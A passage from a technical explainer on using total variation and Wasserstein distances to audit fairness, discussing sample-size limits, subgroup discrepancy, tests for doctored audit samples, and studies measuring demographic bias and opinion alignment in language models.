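Neither correction accounts for pairs sharing groups. A permutation test can do so by repeatedly shuffling the labels of all ten groups at once and recording the largest of the 45 TVs each time. A pair then counts as different if its measured TV exceeds 95% of these maxima. This works best with groups of similar size, since otherwise the smallest groups produce most of the maxima and a real difference between two large groups can go undetected. Whatever the correction, the pair with the largest measured TV ranks first partly by chance, so the auditor should measure it again on new data before quoting a figure.

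### One output or several at once

The sample sizes above are for comparing one output, such as a career or a score. Comparing several outputs jointly takes far more data. Suppose an auditor extracts five attributes from each answer, each with four equally likely values, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. With 100 answers per group, the two samples share so few combinations that TV averages about 0.91 even when the groups are identical. Bringing that average down to 0.05 takes about 130,000 answers per group. For any single attribute, TV between identical groups averages 0.10 with 100 answers per group.

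W1 has the same problem with several numerical outputs. Panaretos and Zemel report that the average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for a single output with a limited range, but no faster than 1/n^(1/d) for d outputs that vary continuously, with d at least 3. This is because n points scattered through d dimensions leave gaps roughly 1/n^(1/d) wide, and the probability in those gaps has to move about that far to reach the nearest point. Halving the error therefore takes about 4 times as much data for one output, 8 times for three and 1,024 times for ten.

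With real outputs, the measured distance often converges faster than this at first. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the rate can change as the sample grows. If salary, bonus and pension nearly determine one another, the three behave almost like one output until the sample is large enough to pick up the small variations between them.

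*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) lists how many samples common distances need as the number of dimensions grows. The number grows exponentially for TV, W2 and several others, and the entry for W1 is infinity.

That entry is wrong for outputs with a limited range. In the table above, the chance W1 for scores from 0 to 1 is 0.044 with 100 scores per group and 0.004 with 10,000, so a finite sample can reach any chosen accuracy. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) derives error bounds for finite samples in any number of dimensions. *Sample Complexity of Bias Detection with Subsampled Point-to-Subspace Distances* (Martinez Matilla and Marecek, 2025), which shares an author with the first paper and appeared within a day of it, states that the sample size needed for W1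 grows exponentially, as it does for the other distances.

The infinite entry comes from a theorem in *Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023), which is about what computers can calculate, not about sample size. In some problems, a tiny change in the inputs makes the best solution jump to a quite different one. A computer reads real numbers only to finite precision, so it cannot always determine which side of the jump it is on. For W1, the theorem shows that no program can always find the function that reaches the maximum, or even come within a fixed error of it. Lee and colleagues point out that the best value can be computable even when the best solution is not.

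Infinity would be correct in one sense. If outputs have no upper limit, no single sample size works for every distribution, because a sample of any size can miss a rare, enormous value. A sample of 1,000 answers, for example, would miss the one-in-10,000 currency error about 90% of the time. But in that sense the entry for W2 would have to be infinite too, since W2 is never smaller than W1.

### Searching subgroups instead

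Němeček and colleagues propose a distance that needs less data, the maximum subgroup discrepancy. It can compare the people who received a favourable output with those who did not, rather than comparing the outputs of two groups. A subgroup is everyone who has certain values of one or more protected attributes, such as all women, or all black women over 60. The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all subgroups, between a subgroup's share of one population and its share of the other.

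Suppose young women, older women, young men and older men make up 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the people a firm accepts, and 25% each of those it rejects. Each of the four shares differs by 0.15, while women as a whole and young people as a whole make up half of both populations, so the maximum subgroup discrepancy is 0.15. TV is 0.30 because it also includes sets such as "young women or older men", which no combination of attribute values describes. Since TV includes every subgroup as well as these other sets, the maximum subgroup discrepancy is never larger than TV.

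The guarantee is as follows. With m yes/no attributes and N records in the smaller sample, the chance is at least 1 − 2δ that

true discrepancy ≤ measured discrepancy + 4 × √((2m + ln(2/δ)) / (2N)).

For 14 attributes, 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.16, and with 100,000 records it is 0.05. The proof resembles the Bonferroni correction. A subgroup can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, so m attributes give at most 3^m subgroups. The chance of a large error in any one subgroup's share falls exponentially as N grows, so N only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, which is proportional to m. The constant is larger than necessary, and applying Hoeffding's inequality directly, the standard bound on errors in sample shares, would halve the margin.

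The discrepancy needs less data largely because estimating it is an easier problem. It can also be small even when a small minority is treated very differently. Suppose a firm accepts 5,000 of 10,000 applicants and rejects all 100 members of one subgroup. The subgroup makes up 2% of the rejected applicants and none of the accepted ones, so it contributes a discrepancy of only 0.02.

Němeček and colleagues tested their distance on ten datasets from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US census survey. Five compare Californians by an outcome, such as whether they earn more than 50,000 dollars. The other five compare the populations of two states, such as Hawaii and Maine, on 14 attributes that define about 5.8 billion subgroups. They calculated each distance five times at each sample size, from 1,000 records to the full dataset. TV often changed by 0.3 between the smallest and the largest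 sample, and the Wasserstein distances were also slow to stabilize. The upward bias is a likely cause, since 14 attributes produce so many combinations.

The maximum subgroup discrepancy settled with much less data. So did maximum mean discrepancy, a distance based on average similarity between records, although it has no comparable guarantee. The subgroup discrepancy also separated cases that the Wasserstein distances scored alike. Those distances were between 0.15 and 0.2 both for Hawaii against Maine and for Mississippi against New Hampshire, but the largest subgroup gap was about 0.7 in one comparison and 0.3 in the other. However, the subgroup discrepancy tended to vary more between random samples than the other distances did, probably because it depends on a single extreme subgroup. No one knows the true distances for these populations, so the test measures how stable each estimate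 is, not how accurate.

Martinez Matilla and Marecek suggest another shortcut. They test whether a subgroup's share in every cell of a histogram is within a set margin of the general population's, but check only a random selection of cells. This saves computing time, but the auditor still needs enough data to estimate the cells. Many small gaps can also pass the test and add up to a large TV. For example, if each of 20 cells holds 5% of the population, and a subgroup has 9% in ten of them and 1% in the others, every gap is 0.04 but TV is 0.40.

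### How far would the data have to move?

Earthmover distance can also measure how far a dataset is from one on which a model would be fair. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, do this for models that predict a number. They call a model fair if its average prediction is the same for both groups. Their test finds the cheapest way to move people's features until this holds, without moving anyone to the other group, and its statistic is the average squared distance moved. For a linear model, their formula simplifies to

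(group 1's share) × (group 2's share) × (gap in average predictions / slope)²,

where the slope is the fastest rate at which the prediction can change as the features change. With groups of equal size, a gap of 0.4 and a slope of 2, everyone moves by 0.1 and the statistic is 0.01. The auditor multiplies it by the number of people and compares the result with a known distribution, so no shuffling is needed.

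This form of the test uses transport costs but detects only differences in means, so the two groups of test scores with equal means and different spreads would pass. In simulations, it detected unfair models more often than a permutation test once samples exceeded 90, though the permutation test did slightly better when the gap was small. The new test also flagged fair models less often in almost every setting. But a permutation test at the 5% level should flag about 5% of fair models, so the new test's lower rate partly means that it requires stronger evidence than the auditor asked for.

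Li and colleagues applied the test to six models that predict Portuguese students' final grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, without using gender. The gap between girls and boys was significant for all six models in Portuguese and for none in mathematics. A larger gap did not always have a smaller p-value. One Portuguese model had a gap of 0.07 points and a p-value of 0.01, while a mathematics model had a gap of 0.17 and a p-value of 0.08. Although significant, a gap of 0.07 points is unlikely to matter to any student.

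In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) study how unfair a model could become if the data changed slightly. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people each from standard datasets and recalculated common fairness measures, which varied widely even when the model stayed the same. Sampling error explains much of this variation. With 500 people in each group and half of them selected, the measured gap in selection rates varies by about six percentage points in either direction.

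One way to account for limited data is to report the largest gap between the groups' rates over all datasets within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the sample. The gap changes only when people cross the model's decision boundary, so the worst case moves the people closest to it. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 people in group 1 and 40 of 100 in group 2. Four people in group 1 are 0.05 below the cut-off, and four in group 2 are 0.05 above it. Moving these eight people across raises the gap from 0.10 to 0.18, although the average move over all 200 people is only 0.002. The worst-case gap is larger when a group is smaller, because each person who crosses changes the group's rate by more.

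Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with a large enough sample, the worst-case gap calculated from it is very likely to be at least as large as the true gap. The distance the auditor has to allow for shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the sample size. This avoids the slow rates that come with many dimensions because the guarantee covers one figure for a limited family of models, not the whole distribution. In their test on home-equity loan applications, the worst-case gap usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset, as the theory predicts. The constants in the theorem depend on the model family and have no stated values, so an auditor cannot yet use it to calculate how large a distance to allow.

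A sample can also differ from the population because somebody chose it to look fair. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that gives its auditor an altered sample, while a supervisory authority has access to the full data. The authority can measure the submitted sample's distance from the full data and compare it with the distances of many honest random samples of the same size. If the submitted sample is further away than 95% of them, the authority has reason to investigate.

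Such checks exposed many of the altered samples in seven datasets, and larger samples made alteration harder to hide. In the Adult census data, the lower selection rate was 0.30 times the higher one. An altered sample could raise this ratio to 0.54 without detection if it contained a tenth of the data, but only to 0.42 if it contained a fifth. Alteration was hardest to detect where the original ratio was close to the legal threshold of 0.8, or where favourable outcomes were very rare, because small changes were then enough. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to require large samples, combine several distances, and not let the company choose the sample.

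## What have the two distances shown about language models?

In 2019, Huang, Zhang and colleagues applied W1 to generated text in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence, changed only the country, occupation or name in it, and collected many continuations of each version. A classifier scored every continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and they used W1 to compare the scores of the different versions. By the identity of Jiang and colleagues, this W1 is the average gap, over all cut-offs, between the versions' shares of text that count as positive, so nobody has to choose a single cut-off.

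W1 also reflects differences in spread that average sentiment hides. Huang and colleagues found considerable differences in models trained on news articles and on Wikipedia. The result depends on the classifier, though, because if the classifier scores a sentence about bakers higher than the same sentence about accountants, W1 rises even when the texts otherwise match.

### Comparing a model with survey respondents

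In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used W1 to compare language models' answers with people's. They asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Here a distance of zero means that the model answers as the group does, not that it treats different groups alike. They divided W1 by its largest possible value on each question and found that the models were about as far from US groups as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

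W1 needs a number for each answer. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) reuse Santurkar and colleagues' numbers. They number ordered answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, give a hedge the average of the other answers' numbers, and exclude refusals. For a question about whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest, "men are better" counts as 1, "women are better" as 2 and "no difference" as 1.5.

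This coding affects how a hedging model scores. Suppose a group splits evenly between "men are better" and "women are better". A model that always answers "no difference" and a model that always answers "men are better" both have a W1 distance of 0.5 from the group. The TV distance is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Leaving out refusals has a larger effect. A model that refuses nine times in ten, but otherwise answers in the group's proportions, gets a distance of zero.

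Some codes also impose an order on answers that have none. For a question about what is best for a woman who wants to reach a top executive position, having children early counts as 1, waiting until her career is established as 2 and not having children as 3. Merzlyakova and colleagues judge that only about 40% of the questions have clearly ordered answers. They therefore report W1 alongside the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order and includes refusals. The Jensen-Shannon distance uses logarithms of probability ratios to measure how far two distributions are from their average, and runs from 0 to 1.

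They tested three small models on 158 questions about gender and collected ten answers to each version of each question. In the first format, the model chose from a list of options. In the second, it wrote freely, and another model matched its text to one of the options. In the third, it rated its agreement with a statement built from each option. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and those of the US public.

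| Format and distance | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, W1 | 0.203 | 0.226 | 0.246 |
| Multiple choice, Jensen-Shannon | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Free text, W1 | 0.249 | 0.272 | 0.271 |
| Free text, Jensen-Shannon | 0.508 | 0.475 | 0.548 |
| Agreement ratings, W1 | 0.161 | 0.122 | 0.112 |
| Agreement ratings, Jensen-Shannon | 0.305 | 0.220 | 0.202 |

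For free text, Mistral is closest on W1, but Llama is closest on Jensen-Shannon distance. Refusals may be part of the reason, because only Jensen-Shannon counts them, and the second model labelled 1.6% of Llama's free-text answers as refusals, against 5.1% of Mistral's and 6.1% of Gemma's. Jensen-Shannon distance is also more sensitive than TV to rare answers. If one group always gives the same answer and another gives a second answer 1% of the time, TV is 0.01 but the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.07. The table therefore does not show which model would be closest on TV.

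The answer format affects the results more than the choice of distance. Mistral is closest or tied for closest on multiple choice, but furthest on agreement ratings under both distances. Ratings produce low distances partly because of how researchers convert them into shares. If a model rates three options at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, dividing by the total gives shares of 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125, although the model never chose among the options. A model that mildly agrees with everything gets nearly equal shares, which will often be closer to a divided public than those of a model that always picks the same option.

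### When single questions match but the pattern does not

Williams and colleagues compare two ways of making a model answer like a given group. Persona prompting instructs Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to answer as, for example, a person born and raised in Germany. OpinionGPT adds to the same model a small set of weights trained on posts from one Reddit forum, such as AskAGerman. For each of ten groups, the model answered every question 500 times under each method. They then compared its answers with those in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values, using W1 for the 175 ordered questions and TV for the 18 nominal ones.

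The average distance was 0.198 for OpinionGPT and 0.219 for persona prompting. On a four-point question, a distance of 0.2 of the range is 0.6 of a step. With 500 answers, only about 0.01 to 0.02 of that distance is due to chance. OpinionGPT was closer for eight of the ten groups. Omitting the 18 nominal questions changed the groups' scores by only about 0.01, so using TV for those questions matters little. This check does not show what TV would give on the 175 ordered questions.

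OpinionGPT's advantage of 0.021 is smaller than the effect of some settings. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered OpinionGPT's distance from 0.223 to 0.192, although it kept its advantage at every temperature tested. Reversing the answer options moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. W1 is never smaller than the gap in means, so the distance between the model's answers in the two orders was at least about 0.20, roughly its distance from the survey respondents. Williams and colleagues reversed the options in half of the samples, which balances the effect on the mean but can add spread that neither order would produce alone.

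Persona prompting also varied its answers too little, giving the same answer every time on 6 to 17 questions per group, compared with 0 to 7 for OpinionGPT. OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than the real group's.

Williams and colleagues then tested whether the models reproduce the connections between questions. For every pair of questions with ordered answers, they calculated how strongly the ten groups' average answers rise and fall together, and correlated each model's pattern with the human one. A perfect match would score 1, and two random halves of the human data score 0.999.

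| Measure | OpinionGPT | Persona prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance on single questions | 0.198 | 0.219 |
| Match with human pattern, questions | 0.090 | 0.158 |
| Match with human pattern, topics | −0.018 | 0.240 |
| Typical error in the correlations, questions | 0.638 | 0.679 |
| Typical error in the correlations, topics | 0.718 | 0.676 |

OpinionGPT was closer to the human answers on single questions but worse at reproducing which questions go together, although its correlations between questions had the smaller typical error. Neither method came close to the human pattern of correlations.

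Switching between TV and W1 would not reveal this failure, because both are computed one question at a time here. In the earlier example of salaries and remote days, two groups matched on each part of the offer but not on the combination. A distance between whole sets of answers could detect such a mismatch, but the models answered each question in a separate prompt, so no simulated person gave a full set of answers.

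### One question on a ten-point scale

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) used a single question, "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 to 10. They described 63 personas by country, sex, age and education, and collected 100 answers per persona from each of three models. They divided W1 by 9, its largest possible value, and averaged it by country.

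| Respondents | Bielik 11B (from Poland) | Gemma 3 12B (from the United States) | Qwen3 4B (from China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |

Slovakia stands in for Poland, which the survey did not cover. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that no model favours its home country, and that the Chinese model is furthest from Chinese respondents.

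The reported distance of 0.199 between Gemma and Chinese respondents conflicts with the paper's description of Gemma as answering 7 for nearly all personas, whatever their country. Chinese respondents average 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would be at least 4.2 points away from them, or 0.47 after the division by 9. A distance of 0.199 implies that Gemma's average answer for Chinese personas was at most about 4.6, unless the personas' averages differ greatly from the national one. Either the description or the figure must be wrong. If the true figure is near 0.47, Gemma is closest to Americans, and the conclusion fails for one of the three models.

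The choice of W1 also affects the score of a model that gives only one answer. Such a model gets its smallest W1 by always giving the group's median answer, and its smallest TV by always giving the most common one. In the United States, 39% of respondents chose 10 and the average was 6.7. A model that always answered 10 would have a W1 of about 0.37 and a TV of 0.61. Gemma, with nearly all its answers at 7, has a W1 of 0.293, but its TV must be larger than 0.61 because fewer than 39% of Americans chose 7. Gemma is therefore closer to Americans by W1 and the model that always answers 10 is closer by TV, though neither reproduces the range of American opinion.

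Czolgowski and Iyasele also tried to correct the models. They trained Bielik further on the answers that its five worst-matched personas, all American, most often gave to non-religious questions. The distance for those five fell by 17% on average, from 0.32–0.37 to 0.28–0.29. The average distance for the other 58 personas rose by 0.019, which was not statistically significant. Among these 58, it rose by about half (0.077) for Chinese personas and fell by 0.032 for Slovak ones. The same procedure failed for Qwen, whose distance rose for four of its five target personas.

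### Advice that depends on the speaker's voice

The survey studies measure whether a model can imitate a group, while Lin and colleagues, in the study of speech models described earlier, measure whether a model treats people differently. They gave 12 models recordings of 91 actors, 48 male and 43 female, reading the same 12 sentences with different emotions. They asked the models to suggest hobbies, write a story about an imaginary person, assess a job candidate, cast an actor and profile a luxury shopper. A language model extracted attributes such as occupation from the responses, and a human checker agreed with 97.2% of 2,280 extracted values.

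The average gender score across the models was 14.0 out of 100 for hobbies, 12.1 for stories, 10.6 for shopping, 6.1 for casting and 1.9 for job candidates. With two groups, a score of 14.0 is a TV of 0.14. DeSTA, the model with the highest score, suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men.

Lin and colleagues test each score by shuffling whole speakers between groups. The test matters most for accents, where they had one recording from each of 406 speakers across six native languages. For hobbies, one model's score of 16.4 was not significant, while another's score of 5.6 was. A model whose suggestions vary more produces larger gaps by chance. The gender data had many more recordings, and a score of 0.57 for casting was significant, although a TV below 0.01 is unlikely to matter.

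TV suits hobbies and occupations, which have no order, but it also treats near-synonyms as completely different. If a model answers men only with "hiking" and women only with "trail walking", TV is 1. Lin and colleagues reduce this problem by dropping values that occur fewer than ten times. Changing this threshold changes the scores but hardly affects the ranking of the models by gender score. W1 with a ground distance between activities would handle the synonyms directly, but would require choosing those distances.

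Other attributes do have an order, which TV ignores. For example, the job assessment recommends entry-level, standard or premium pay. If an auditor coded each attribute in that task as three equally spaced levels and divided W1 by the range, each gender score would be between half the TV score and the full TV score. The task's average would then be between 1.0 and 1.9, which would still be the lowest even if the other tasks' scores also halved. An individual model's rank on that task could change.

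A model can also score low by giving nearly the same output for everyone. Most models defaulted to average competence and average pay for job candidates. This satisfies parity, but it doesn't show what the models would do if they distinguished between candidates.

### Thirty responses and eight scores

In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) asked four models for advice on cycling and walking safety, public transit, driving in bad weather and congestion pricing. Each question began with one of 12 self-introductions that varied age, gender, place and race. They collected 30 responses for each combination of model, topic and self-introduction, 5,760 in all. Two other models then rated each response from 0 to 4 on eight qualities, including caution, technical detail and mention of cost.

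Each response is a point in eight dimensions, and an index based on W2 measures how far apart the personas' points are. Congestion pricing had the highest average index, 1.96. Responses on contested policy topics varied up to 1.6 times as much between personas as advice on bad weather.

Thirty responses per persona are too few to estimate a distance in eight dimensions. Suppose two personas receive advice from exactly the same distribution, and each of the eight scores is independently 2 or 3 with equal probability. There are 256 possible combinations, so most responses have no exact match among the other persona's 30. The squared distance between two responses is the number of scores on which they differ. Even if each response were paired with the closest of the other persona's 30, the pairs would differ on 1.24 scores on average. No transport plan can have a lower average, so the measured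 W2 is typically at least √1.24, or about 1.1, although the true distance is zero. W1 would be at least about 1.0, so using it instead would not help.

If the index averages such distances between pairs of personas, noise of this size could account for more than half of the 1.96. The true share could be lower, since scores for caution and for acknowledging risk probably rise together, or higher, since real scores can span the whole range from 0 to 4. Each persona has 60 ratings from the two judges, but only 30 responses.

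Noise could also affect the comparison between topics. If a model's advice varies more from answer to answer on congestion pricing than on other topics, the measured distance there is larger even when the persona makes no difference. Shuffling the persona labels within each topic would give the right baseline for that topic, and only a distance above it would be evidence of unequal advice.

The sample is more useful for comparing one score at a time. In the same example, chance produces a W1 of about 0.10 points between two personas on a single score, so a true shift of half a point would stand out. More responses would not resolve disagreement among the judges, however. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It was 0.42 for caution, 0.13 for equity language and −0.35 for technical detail. Rafe and Das therefore emphasize relative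 patterns over absolute scores, but a distance that combines all eight scores still includes those on which the judges disagree.

### Audits that use other statistics

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, the 2025 study of salary advice, used rank tests to decide whether personas received different suggestions. A rank test for two groups ranks all the suggestions together and checks whether one group's tend to be higher. The result is the same whether the salaries are in dollars or logarithms, and one answer inflated by a currency error barely affects it.

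The same property means that the test does not measure the size of a gap. If one group always hears 80 thousand dollars, the test gives the same result whether the other always hears 79 thousand or 30 thousand. It can also miss a difference in spread, such as the one between group 1 and the third group in the salary example. A member of the third group hears the higher figure in exactly half of the 16 possible pairs, so the test detects no tendency in either direction, although W1 is 10 thousand dollars. For salaries, W1 gives the size of the difference in dollars, and the rank test is a useful check that a few extreme answers do not explain that difference.

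*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) reports an audit of 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. It covered hiring, lending and emergency care, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes/no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

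For the yes/no decisions, TV is the size of the gap between groups, so a distance would have added nothing. The gap between Black and White applicants in hiring was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. For ratings, the audit compares averages. Applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher in hiring, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092 before correction. W1 could be larger if names also changed the spread of the ratings. But chance variation inflates an estimated distance and doesn't inflate a signed difference in averages, so the signed difference is better for detecting a very small shift in one direction.

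Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest group effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the audit doesn't establish that position matters more than group. If an auditor always listed one group first, either distance would count the effect of position as a difference between groups.

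Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar error in one of their own checks. After they reworded the instructions, applications with White names averaged 3.43 and those with Black names averaged 3.01, so W1 was at least 0.42 points. But the schedule had paired the Black names with weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. Once each application appeared equally often with names from each group, the gap was close to zero.
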